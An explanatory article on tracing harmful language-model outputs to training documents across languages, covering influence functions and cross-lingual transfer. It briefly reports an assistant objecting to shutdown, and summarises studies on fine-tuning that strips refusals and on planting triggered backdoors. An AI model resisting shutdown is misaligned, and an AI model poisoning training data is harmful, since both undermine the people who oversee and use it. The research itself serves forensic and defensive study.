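# Tracing harmful model behaviors back to training documents across languages

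## What does it mean to trace an output to a document in another language?

Training data attribution estimates how much each document in a language model's training data contributed to a given output. Researchers use it to study why models behave as they do, and developers could use it to find and remove the documents behind a harmful answer. Most tests of attribution methods have paired English documents with English outputs. But models learn from many languages and can often repeat in one what they learned in another, so the documents behind a harmful answer may be in a language nobody thought to search.

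Suppose a woman in Ankara asks a chatbot, in Turkish, whether her son, who has type 1 diabetes, really needs his injections. The chatbot replies in Turkish that cinnamon extract can replace insulin. This is false, and a patient who acts on it can die. The only documents in the model's training data that teach this claim are some forty English pages from supplement sellers and health forums. An investigator has the Turkish answer and wants to find those pages.

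### How a document leaves its mark on a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The loss measures how bad a prediction was, and is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. From the loss, software computes a gradient, which is the direction and size of the parameter change that would improve the model's predictions on that text. The software adjusts the parameters a little and moves on to the next batch. Fine-tuning is the same general kind of training on a much smaller set of text, often example conversations, and it turns a text predictor into an assistant.

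Training doesn't record which document changed which parameter. Each of the forty English pages changed the parameters slightly, and a huge number of later documents changed the same parameters again. The model also uses those parameters to produce Turkish, so an English page can affect a Turkish answer.

There is some direct evidence that it does. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) identified the ten English training sequences with the highest estimated influence on an English exchange in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. They then translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish and estimated the influence of the same ten sequences on the translations. This influence was close to zero in a model with 810 million parameters, but it grew with model size up to 52 billion parameters, the largest they tried.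 They tested only this query and one other, and they estimated influence rather than measuring it by retraining a model, but the results make the Ankara case plausible.

The query is the prompt and output whose origin the investigator is tracing, and the query language is the language of that text, here Turkish. The source language is the language of the training document that caused the behavior, here English.

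### Three meanings of "source"

"Which document did this come from?" can be a question about cause, support or resemblance, and the answers differ for the cinnamon claim.

The causal question is how the output would have differed if the developer had left a document out of training. The cleanest test is to retrain the model without the document and give it the same prompt. Retraining a large model for each suspect document is far too expensive, so attribution methods estimate the difference, mostly from gradients.

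Tracing an output also requires deciding what counts as a different output. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) use the example of a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. A document mattered if the model trained without it outputs "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if that model outputs "3,475,000 meters", which is the same claim in different words. This standard makes sense for the cinnamon answer too, since a retrained model that words the same advice differently is no safer. Existing methods mostly measure the change in loss on the original wording instead.

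A document textually supports an output if it states or implies the output's claim. Worledge and colleagues call this corroborative attribution, and they call the counterfactual kind contributive. Support does not depend on the model. If a different chatbot gave the same answer, the same documents would support it, whether or not any model was trained on them. Judging support across languages requires a bilingual reader or a decent translation.

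Resemblance is the easiest of the three to search for. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a response and the full training data of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For one of these models, the data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, and a search takes about four and a half seconds. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the response, and that it is not a citation. In the Ankara case, a verbatim search on the Turkish text will miss the forty pages altogether, because the answer says *tarçın* and the pages say *cinnamon*.

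Verbatim matches can be uninformative even when the output and the document are in the same language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the same tool to moral judgments that OLMo-2-32B wrote in English and in other languages. Overlap with the training text was low in every language. Of the tokens that matched, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% were in the decision.

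Here is how four imaginary training documents would fare in the cinnamon case:

| Training document | Would leaving it out change the Turkish answer? | Does it state the claim? | Does it resemble the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English supplement page: cinnamon replaces insulin | Probably, if the similar pages go too | Yes | No |
| Turkish hospital page quoting the claim to refute it | Perhaps, for the worse | No | Very closely |
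| English page: a herb replaces blood pressure pills | Perhaps | No | No |
| Bilingual recipes pairing *cinnamon* with *tarçın* | Perhaps | No | Slightly |

A word search would rank the hospital page first, but deleting it would be a mistake. The recipes are a peculiarity of the cross-language setting. If the model needed them to connect the two words, they have a real counterfactual effect on the Turkish answer, and a perfect measurement of cause would list them even though they don't contain the falsehood. An investigator looking for misinformation therefore needs both cause and support, as Worledge and colleagues argue for misleading sources in general. The investigator first finds which documents influenced the model, then checks which of those contain the falsehood.

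Researchers have also measured the split between cause and support, though so far only in English. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on English web text, then searched all 365 million passages for the origins of about 5,400 facts. They compared BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, with TrackStar, their own gradient-based method. BM25 placed a passage that states the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, and TrackStar did so for 51.5%. They then trained the model for one extra step on each retrieved passage and checked how much the probability of the fact rose. TrackStar's passages raised it by 2.11% on average, and BM25's by 0.83%. The passages with the largest effect often did not contain the fact.

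Some of TrackStar's top passages look strange but make sense if the model was guessing. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top passage was the biography of a California professor whose first name is Alemayehu. The model probably guessed from the name. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because one extra training step at the end only roughly approximates training without the document from the start. They also may not carry over to a Turkish query, where a ranking by shared words should do much worse.

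### Citing a retrieved page is a different task

Many chatbots now search for documents before they answer, and then cite what they found. The possible sources are then a handful of known passages in the model's input. In the Ankara case, the model had no such passages. The claim is stored somewhere in its parameters, and the source could be anywhere in the training corpus.

Even the easier task often goes wrong across languages. Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, studied a system that takes a question in one language, retrieves Wikipedia passages in any language and writes a short answer from them. They hired speakers of Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu to judge whether the passages supported the answers, using machine translation for passages in other languages. Even among answers that exactly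 matched the reference answer, 7% in Telugu and 47% in Japanese had no support in any passage the system had used.

For instance, when asked in Bengali for the mother tongue of the Marma people, the system correctly answered Burmese after retrieving a passage about the Burmese language that never mentions the Marma. Some of the yes/no answers were apparently lucky guesses. Muller and colleagues also suggest that the model may already have stored the fact in its parameters during training. If so, the answer did not come from the retrieved passage, and only training data attribution could identify its source. They leave answers produced without any retrieved text to future work.

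A citation is at most a model's claim that a document supports its output, and the document's language also affects how accurate that claim is. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) gave models the same evidence documents in different languages, and every model cited most accurately when the document was in English.

### What an investigator needs

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of access, all of which assume that the investigator has the training data. If she also has the training algorithm and the money to run it, she can retrain the model on different subsets of the data. If she has checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, she can follow how documents changed the model's parameters along the way. If she has only the final parameters besides the data, she can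 do neither.

An investigator in that last position can't go back and see what a page contributed, so Wei and colleagues propose measuring sensitivity instead. The investigator trains the finished model a bit further, once on all the data and once with a single document missing, and compares the outputs. For the cinnamon pages, this would show how sensitive the chatbot is to them now, which is related to, but not the same as, whether it learned the claim from them.

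Outsiders rarely get even that far. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes levels of access ranging from full access to queries only, and a Turkish health authority investigating a commercial chatbot would normally be limited to queries. Training data are among the things companies disclose least, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025), a report on who uses these methods and why, identifies labs' unwillingness or inability to share data, for reasons including competition and privacy, as the main barrier to public tracing on frontier models. Downloadable models often don't solve this problem, since most are released as weights without the training data.

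Exceptions include a pair of models from Swiss public institutions, described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). They were released with weights, major intermediate checkpoints, training code and openly downloadable training data. They build on a first generation trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages. With enough computing power, an outsider could in principle investigate the Ankara case from end to end on a model like this.

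### Why there is often no single document

If the developer deletes one of the forty pages and retrains, the model still learns the claim from the other thirty-nine, and the Turkish answer may well stay the same. In that case, the deleted page had no effect on the answer by the strict counterfactual test, and the same is true of each other page deleted on its own. Yet deleting all forty would remove the claim, so a set of documents can cause an output even when no single document in the set does.

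Real behaviors seem to be spread out like this, usually over far more than forty documents. On the scale that Grosse and colleagues use, an influence of 1 means that adding one copy of a training sequence would multiply the probability of the whole output by about 2.7. In their plots for eight queries to their largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1. Still, in a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. General skills are probably even more diffuse. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) points out that a model learns arithmetic because many examples push its parameters in a shared direction, with no single example responsible.

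In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied a version of OLMo 3 that favors certain answers when many would be acceptable. When asked for a random popular butterfly, for example, it answered "Monarch" thirty times out of thirty. They searched the fine-tuning data for a single example that could explain each of 1,590 such preferences, and found one for only a small fraction. The search required shared keywords and excluded the pretraining data, where many of the most persistent preferences seem to originate, so it may have missed some sources.

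When no document stands out, an investigator can ask the coarser question of which stage of training produced the behavior. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) develops estimates of this kind and warns against reading them as proof that a particular person was at fault. The same caution applies to documents. A high score for a supplement seller's page does not show that the page alone caused the Ankara answer.

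In some cases a definite set of documents does exist, because someone planted it in the training data. Planting data to make a model misbehave is called poisoning. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Once the documents are known, whether planted or not, a developer might try unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen them. For the forty cinnamon pages, the developer would have to ask the changed model the mother's question again, in Turkish as well as in English.

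## How does training data in one language change behavior in another?

A language model uses the same parameters for English and Turkish. It passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called a representation. In the first and last few layers, the representations depend heavily on the language of the text. In the middle layers, a sentence and its translation tend to produce similar representations.

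Suppose that training on a supplement page adjusts the middle layers so that the idea of replacing insulin leads to the idea of cinnamon. A Turkish question about skipping insulin may produce a similar representation in those layers, which the adjusted parameters then also shift toward cinnamon. The last layers turn the result into Turkish words, including *tarçın* (cinnamon), so the model can make the claim in Turkish without having trained on a Turkish page that makes it.

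It is harder to say how often this happens. The sharing is only partial, and experiments on planted behaviors have found transfer rates from 0% to nearly 100%.

### Models share representations even without translations

Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, tested whether a model learns to connect two languages from parallel documents, which are translations of one another. They trained four models from scratch on English and Finnish. Each had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 200 billion tokens. Translated sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training text.

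All four models developed shared representations, including the one trained without translation pairs. Leino and Tiedemann ran 20,000 English sentences and their Finnish translations through each model and measured the correlation between the two sets of representations. It reached about 0.7 in the middle layers of every model, well above the level in an untrained model. In layers 14 and 15 of 24, close to 60% of the neurons responded in nearly the same way to both languages. The most language-specific neurons were mainly in the first and last few layers.

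The researchers also had the models continue English stories while adding a fixed vector to the representations to push the output toward Finnish. On a scale from 1 to 4, the Finnish written by the model trained without translation pairs scored 3.7 for fluency, compared with 3.8 when the model continued a Finnish version of the story without the vector. Its continuations fit the story less well (2.3 against 2.9) but were still related to it. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the model was using what it had read in English to write Finnish.

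Translation pairs seemed to make the model share representations between languages earlier in training, but made little difference by the end. Leino and Tiedemann suggest that models may share representations because they have a limited number of parameters. Another possibility is that the ordinary web text contained undetected translations. All four models also drew 5% of their text from the translation collections, to keep the subject matter similar, so the 0% model may have seen both halves of some pairs, just not side by side. The experiment also covered only one pair of languages and fairly small models.

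If the result holds more widely, the bilingual recipes in the Ankara case matter less than they seemed to, because the model could probably connect *cinnamon* with *tarçın* without them.

### Facts transfer less than one might expect

A model that represents two languages similarly can still fail to use in one what it learned in the other. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), studied this in OLMo-7B, which was trained mostly on English. They asked the model for 1,197 simple facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages including Turkish. They repeated the test at many checkpoints, up to about 1.7 trillion tokens of training. For each fact in each language, they also counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer.

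Whether the model knew a fact depended mostly on this count. Across all languages, the correlation between the logarithm of the count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93. English accuracy reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely improved after that, while accuracy in most other languages remained far lower. This persistent gap suggests that facts do not transfer freely between languages.

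The model answered some questions correctly even though the fact was relatively rare in that language. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the document count that best separated correct from incorrect answers, then examined the correct answers about facts that appeared in fewer documents. There were 373 of these in Turkish and 7 in English. The researchers attribute such answers mainly to transfer from English. The model represented these facts more similarly to their English versions than it did the rare facts it got wrong. Many of the facts concerned continents or religions. Languages in the Latin alphabet also benefited from names that look alike, such as *Bulgaria* and the Turkish *Bulgaristan*.

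The Turkish figure probably overstates the transfer. The cutoff for Turkish was 3,068 documents, which is not rare, compared with 12 for Spanish. A model can also often guess the right continent because there are only a few. Liu and colleagues inferred the transfer from correlations and did not test it by retraining the model without the English documents.

The cinnamon claim is not about a named entity, and the English and Turkish words for cinnamon look nothing alike, so in a model like OLMo-7B, forty English pages might well have no effect on Turkish answers. A larger model trained on more Turkish could behave differently, and Grosse and colleagues' estimates of influence across languages rose with model size.

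### Fine-tuning in one language can weaken refusals in many

Developers train assistants to refuse dangerous requests, and this training is easy to undo. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of two assistants, Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on examples of compliance with harmful requests, using 100 examples in a single language for each copy. The researchers then sent each copy harmful requests in nine languages and counted a violation only when two automated judges both rated the response harmful.

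Fine-tuning Qwen-2 on the English examples alone raised its violation rate from 0–9% to 40–51% across English, Italian, Chinese, Bengali and Arabic. Fine-tuning on other languages also raised the rate in many languages. The fine-tuned models could still answer ordinary questions.

Poppi and colleagues then looked for the parameters responsible. For each language, they scored every parameter by multiplying how far fine-tuning had moved it by its gradient on harmful examples in that language, and selected the top-scoring 20%. In the copy of Qwen-2 fine-tuned on English, the English selection overlapped with the Italian one by 91% and with the Arabic one by 62%. The English selection overlapped by only 36% with one based on harmless English instructions, and random selections would overlap by 20%.

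When Poppi and colleagues copied only the shared parameters into the original Qwen-2, its violation rate rose to between 20% and 32%. They did the same kind of transplant on a version of Llama-3.1 that the open-source community had adapted to Turkish. Its Turkish violation rate rose from 2.9% to 19.4%, although they had used no Turkish text to find the parameters.

When Poppi and colleagues froze these parameters and repeated the fine-tuning, it changed a different set that the languages also shared and did about as much damage. The harm can therefore spread between languages through more than one set of parameters.

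Weakened refusal may spread across languages so easily because the model has little to learn. It can already write a harmful answer in Arabic, and the fine-tuning only has to weaken whatever stops it. A claim about cinnamon and insulin is new content, so these results don't show that it would spread as easily.

### Harmless data can have unpredictable effects

The fine-tuning data don't have to be harmful. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless English examples with the help of an AI model and translated them into eight languages, including Chinese and Irish. They fine-tuned six small assistants (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on one language at a time, then sent each assistant 440 harmful requests, in English and in its fine-tuning language.

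The results differed so much between models that it's hard to state a general rule. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model hardly changed when both the data and the test were in English. After fine-tuning on Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model increased its compliance with English requests, whichever language the data was in. The smallest model, a Qwen model, mostly became less compliant, possibly because fine-tuning had damaged it in general.

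In at least one case, training on Hindi examples had a worse effect in English than in Hindi. It raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's compliance with English requests from 34.5% to 50.5%, while compliance with Hindi requests fell from 23% to 13.7%. With a gentler training setting, English compliance rose to 43% and Hindi compliance rose slightly. Translation quality may explain some of the differences, especially for Irish, where reviewers rated 17% of sampled translations inaccurate.

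An investigator who found that such a model had become less safe in English would have no reason to suspect the Hindi data. Reading the documents wouldn't help, because they contain nothing harmful.

### Some planted behaviors spread almost everywhere

Poisoning experiments give the clearest evidence on transfer, because the researchers know which examples they planted. They also give the most contradictory results.

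*TUBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, on 60,000 examples spread evenly over 12 languages. The main experiments poisoned 1,000 examples in each of two languages, such as Spanish and Indonesian. The poisoned examples planted a backdoor by teaching the model to respond to a trigger with an abusive message, a refusal in English, a refusal in the user's language, or a mention of a brand. *TUBA* then tested the backdoor with the trigger translated into each language.

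He and colleagues summarize their results as attack success rates above 90% in more than 7 of 12 languages, but the detailed results for BLOOM with Spanish and Indonesian poisoned are a little weaker. In three of the four attacks, the success rate exceeded 90% in exactly seven languages, the two poisoned ones plus English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese. The fourth attack, which produced refusals in the user's own language, exceeded 90% in only one language besides the poisoned pair. Across all four attacks, the success rate never exceeded 8% in Korean or 15% in Thai. He and colleagues attribute the weakest transfer to gaps in BLOOM's pretraining data, which did not include Korean or Thai.

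Transfer was much stronger in GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. He and colleagues fine-tuned it on a single language, with 1,000 of 5,000 examples poisoned, and planted refusals in the user's language. The attack success rate averaged over 99% across the 12 languages, whether the poisoned examples were in French or in Chinese. With Thai examples, the average in the other languages was 95%, compared with only 3.7% in GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and less capable model.

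When the backdoor worked in an unpoisoned language in BLOOM, the prompts had representations close to those of the poisoned language, and when it failed, they were farther away. This fits the idea that shared representations carry the behavior from one language to another.

But being good at many languages doesn't guarantee that a model will transfer a behavior between them. In *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) introduced an attack called X-BAT and tested it on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models rated how toxic a text was, and the poisoned examples taught them to label neutral texts toxic whenever a trigger appeared. Beniwal and colleagues poisoned 3.3% of the data, in one of six languages at a time.

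The reported average success rates are 71.6% for Gemma, 18.4% for Llama-3.1 and 13.5% for Aya, but these include tests in the poisoned language itself. Without those tests, the averages are about 66%, 11% and 1%. Aya, which was built to be multilingual, learned the backdoor in each poisoned language but almost never showed it in another.

The direction of transfer also mattered. After Gemma was poisoned in English, the attack worked on 92.6% of Hindi texts, but after it was poisoned in Hindi, the attack worked on only 0.4% of English texts. Llama-3.1 did not follow this pattern. The attack worked on 3% of Hindi texts after English poisoning and on 36.4% of German texts after Hindi poisoning.

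### Why did one replication find no transfer at all?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, survey attacks on fine-tuning and rerun many of them, including a simplified version of He and colleagues' experiment. For that experiment, they fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 4 billion on 6,000 examples in English, Chinese and French. They poisoned 200 examples in either English or Chinese to make the models mention a brand.

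The cross-language tests combined two ways of writing the poisoned examples, three models, two poisoned languages and two clean languages for each poisoned one. The attack success rate was 0% in all 24 tests.

| Study | Models | Poisoned examples | Success in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | BLOOM, 7.1 billion parameters | 2,000 of 60,000, in two languages | 0% to 99.8%, depending on language and attack |
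| He and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 of 5,000, in one language | Nearly 100% for planted refusals from French or Chinese |
| Beniwal and colleagues | Gemma, Llama-3.1 and Aya, 7 to 8 billion parameters | 3.3% of the data, in one language | 66%, 11% and 1% on average |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, 1 to 4 billion parameters | 200 of 6,000, in one language | 0% in all 24 tests |

Li and colleagues think that their models were too small and too weak in other languages. He and colleagues found that larger versions of BLOOM were more vulnerable, which gives this some support. For refusals in the user's language, the attack's average success rate was about 57% on the 7.1-billion-parameter version and nearly 30% on the 560-million-parameter version. But size can't be the whole explanation. The two poisoned languages can account for at most 17 points of the smaller version's rate, so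 some transfer occurred in a model smaller than any that Li and colleagues tested.

The number of poisoned examples doesn't settle the question either. Two hundred is far fewer than 1,000, but He and colleagues also tried 250 in each of two languages and still got average success rates above 40% for three of their attacks. Li and colleagues' poisoned examples made up a larger share of the training data than the ones in that test.

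A more basic problem is that some of the attacks hardly worked even in the language that was poisoned. When Li and colleagues poisoned the 3-billion-parameter Llama in English, it mentioned the brand in at most 1% of its English answers. A behavior that the model has not learned in English can't spread to French, so those zeros provide almost no evidence about transfer. Chinese poisoning worked far better in Chinese, so its zeros are more informative.

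The same three models could be poisoned in a separate English experiment. Li and colleagues planted code meant to appear only with certain topics, and it appeared in 64% to 72% of the relevant answers. When they planted a brand name without any trigger, it appeared in only 4% to 7%. They don't mention a trigger in their description of the cross-language experiment. If there was none, the 1,800 clean examples in the poisoned language trained the model to leave the brand out, which could explain why the English attack failed.

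The choice of behavior probably mattered as well. He and colleagues had difficulty transferring brand mentions from a single language in BLOOM, so they poisoned two. Li and colleagues also used a Chinese version of the phrase in their Chinese examples. To repeat the behavior in English or French, the model would have to translate the phrase or switch to Chinese characters mid-answer. Refusals are easier to transfer because the model can already refuse in every language it handles well.

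The two results don't really contradict each other. The 0% result shows that transfer can fail completely in small models with this kind of attack. It is weak evidence against transfer in larger models, and GPT-4o is much closer to today's chatbots than a 1-billion-parameter model is. A fair test would use the same data to plant the same behavior in models of several sizes, and confirm that each had learned it in the poisoned language before testing other languages.

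### Which languages should an investigator search?

An investigator can't limit the search for poisoned examples to the language of the query. With a Hindi query on Gemma, the poisoned examples could be in English, Spanish or Italian, and with GPT-4o they could be in Thai. Searching only the most common languages in the training data would also be a mistake, since a small amount of data in a less common language can be enough to change behavior in another.

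The investigator also cannot assume that a suspicious document in another language had any effect. Forty English pages that promote cinnamon are a good lead, but a Turkish page making the same claim may have caused the behavior on its own. In Aya, an English backdoor would be a poor explanation for misbehavior in Hindi, even if the investigator found the poisoned examples.

If the investigator has the model's weights, she can measure transfer directly by fine-tuning a copy on a harmless made-up fact in English, confirming that the copy learned it, and asking about it in Turkish. A positive result would show that the model can learn this kind of claim in English and repeat it in Turkish, but not that it did so with the cinnamon pages during pretraining, when it saw them among billions of other documents. None of the experiments above removed pretraining documents in one language and checked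 the model's answers in another, so applying their results to the Ankara case remains an extrapolation.

Transfer can also differ between learning a behavior and removing it. Unlearning in one language often leaves the behavior in place in others, so an investigator who finds the English pages that caused a behavior and has the model unlearn them may still see it in Turkish.

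## How do attribution methods score a training document?

An attribution method scores each training document against a query. Most methods get the score by comparing two gradients. The query's gradient is the parameter change that would make the model more likely to produce the output, here the Turkish claim about cinnamon. The document's gradient is the parameter change that training on the document would cause. If the two point in similar directions, training on the document probably made the output more likely.

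The simplest comparison is a dot product, which multiplies the two gradients direction by direction and adds up the results. A real gradient has one component for each of the model's parameters, often billions. An invented model with three directions is enough to show how language can distort the comparison:

| Text | Shared meaning | English-specific | Turkish-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish query | 1 | 0 | 1 |
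| English source page | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Unrelated Turkish document | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The English source overlaps with the query only in the first direction, so its dot product is 1 × 1 = 1. The unrelated document overlaps only in the Turkish direction, so its dot product is 1 × 2 = 2. The unrelated document therefore ranks above the source that taught the model the claim, just because it is in Turkish.

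### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and machine learning researchers adopted them in 2017. Unlike the dot product alone, they also account for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters.

Suppose training finds the parameters θ that minimize J(θ), the average loss over N documents. If one document is given a little extra weight, ε, training instead minimizes J(θ) + ε L(document, θ), where L is the loss on that document. Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of the document, and −1/N amounts to deleting it.

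At a minimum, the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(document, θ) = 0

When ε changes, θ has to move to keep the left side at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how fast it moves:

H (dθ/dε) + g_document = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g_document

Here g_document is the gradient of the document's loss. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss J, or how fast J rises as the parameters move in each direction. The document's gradient shifts the parameters less in directions of high curvature, because moving in those directions raises the loss on the rest of the data more.

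The last step is the chain rule. The query's loss changes at the rate g_queryᵀ (dθ/dε), where the ᵀ indicates a dot product. A document that lowers this loss makes the output more likely and should get a positive score, so the formula reverses the sign:

score = g_queryᵀ H⁻¹ g_document

(Strictly speaking, the gradient of a loss points toward higher loss, and training moves the opposite way. Reversing both gradients leaves the score unchanged.)

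In the invented example, multiplying by H⁻¹ divides each product by the curvature in its direction. If the curvature is 1 for shared meaning and 8 for each of the two languages, the English source scores 1/1 = 1 and the timetable scores 2/8 = 0.25, so the source ranks first.

These curvature values are assumed for illustration. They are plausible if the corpus contains a lot of Turkish, because every Turkish document relies on the Turkish direction and moving along it would spoil many predictions, while few documents concern cinnamon and insulin. Curvature is an average over the training data, so in a corpus with very little Turkish, the Turkish direction could be almost flat. If its curvature were 1 instead of 8, the timetable would again score higher, by 2 to 1. The influence function contains no specific correction for language, so it helps with a cross-language query only if the language-specific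 directions are the steeper ones.

### Damping can reverse the ranking

Dividing by curvature causes trouble in real networks, where many directions are almost flat and some curve downward. Dividing by a number close to zero produces enormous scores that mean nothing. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive number λ to the curvature in every direction:

score = g_queryᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ g_document

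The I is the identity matrix, which makes the addition the same everywhere. As *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) explains, a large λ makes the calculation stable but biases the result, while a small λ reduces the bias and can make the calculation unstable. In the example, the bias is enough to change the winner:

| Damping λ | English source | Unrelated Turkish document |
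|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.111 | 0.125 |

The order flips at λ = 6. As λ grows further, the differences in curvature matter less, and the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product. The middle row follows a rule that Grosse and colleagues used for their language models, which sets λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. The source ranks first by a comfortable margin in that row, but only because of the curvatures chosen for the example.

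Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, measured how much such settings matter using the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of its data, use the attribution scores to predict each retrained model's output, and take the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. In one test, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The best settings differed between datasets and models. Each LDS required 50 retrained models, which is impractical for a large language model, so Wang and colleagues propose a rule for choosing λ without retraining.

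Tuning λ on English queries could hide the cross-language problem. Suppose the query in the example were in English, with gradient (1,1,0), and the competitor were an unrelated English document, with gradient (0,2,0). The source would then share both meaning and language with the query. It would score higher than the competitor at every value of λ, and would win the plain dot product by 3 to 2. An investigator who tested only this case would have no reason to avoid λ = 8, where the timetable would rank first for her Turkish query.

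### The score describes a nudge to the finished model

The derivation assumed that training ends at a single best set of parameters. But developers usually stop training a language model while its loss is still falling, and a very large model has many sets of parameters that fit the data about equally well. Under these conditions, the score poorly predicts how the model would change if it were retrained without the document.

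In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested on small networks whether influence scores match the effect of removing a training example and retraining. They removed 20 random examples, one at a time, and retrained the network from the same starting point each time. For a simple network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between the influence scores and the actual changes in test loss was −0.55. For a deeper image network, it was 0.09. The scores matched retraining for logistic regression, whose training loss has a single minimum.

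However, the scores closely matched a different quantity, which Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the finished model and finds new parameters that minimize the sum of three terms:

average D(new predictions, old predictions) + ε L(document) + (λ/2) × (distance moved)²

The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the predictions have shifted. Minimizing it here amounts to training the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the correct answers. The second term gives the document its extra weight. The third term keeps the parameters near their starting values, and its λ is the damping from the influence formula. A larger λ keeps the parameters closer to those values, so damping also changes what the score estimates. The correlation between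 scores and PBRF was 0.98 for the digit network and 0.81 for the deeper one.

In practice, researchers also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters. This matrix never has negative curvature, so adding λ always makes it invertible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that with this replacement, the formula gives the exact influence for the PBRF rather than an approximation of the effect of retraining.

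For the Ankara case, retraining would show what the chatbot would have said if it had never seen the supplement pages. The PBRF shows how the finished chatbot would respond if it were adjusted slightly to predict one of those pages better or worse, with everything else held nearly constant. These results can differ greatly if a document mattered early in training and the model later built on what it had learned. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss events such as a model reorganizing its representations. This is a particular concern across languages, because the representations that English and Turkish share develop during training. If the bilingual recipes helped the model connect *cinnamon* with *tarçın* early on, slightly adjusting the finished model might reveal little of their effect.

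The formula scores a group of documents by adding up their individual scores, so the influence of all forty supplement pages is the sum of forty scores. But Bae and colleagues found that the error from treating the response as a straight line grew sharply as they removed more of the data.

A newer method called MAGIC avoids the local approximation by differentiating through every step of a training run. Its score applies only to the run it was computed on, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) warns that the ranking may change if the same training is repeated with a different random seed. The calculation can also overflow when it covers a full run.

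### EK-FAC makes the inverse affordable

The curvature matrix of a model with a billion parameters has a billion rows and a billion columns, so it is too large to store, let alone invert. An older algorithm, LiSSA, avoids building the matrix and works out its effect on one query at a time, but this can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

Grosse and colleagues used a shortcut called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). It first ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own matrix. Even these matrices are too big. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its matrix has about 280 trillion entries.

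A weight's gradient at each token is the product of the signal coming into the weight and the gradient at its output. As a further simplification, EK-FAC assumes that these two vary independently over the training text. The layer's matrix then splits into two smaller ones, one for the incoming signals and one for the output gradients. Each has about 17 million entries, and inverting both is enough to invert the layer's matrix.

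Each small matrix also has axes, called eigenvectors, that don't interact with one another. Combining the two sets gives axes for the whole layer. EK-FAC uses the gradients to measure the curvature along each combined axis, which corrects some of the error from assuming independence. The older K-FAC method lacks this correction. As in the invented example, the software then expresses both gradients along the axes, multiplies them axis by axis, divides each product by its curvature plus λ, and adds up the results.

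The division is needed only once per query, and the result can be compared with any number of documents. Calculating a gradient for every document in the corpus still takes a lot of compute.

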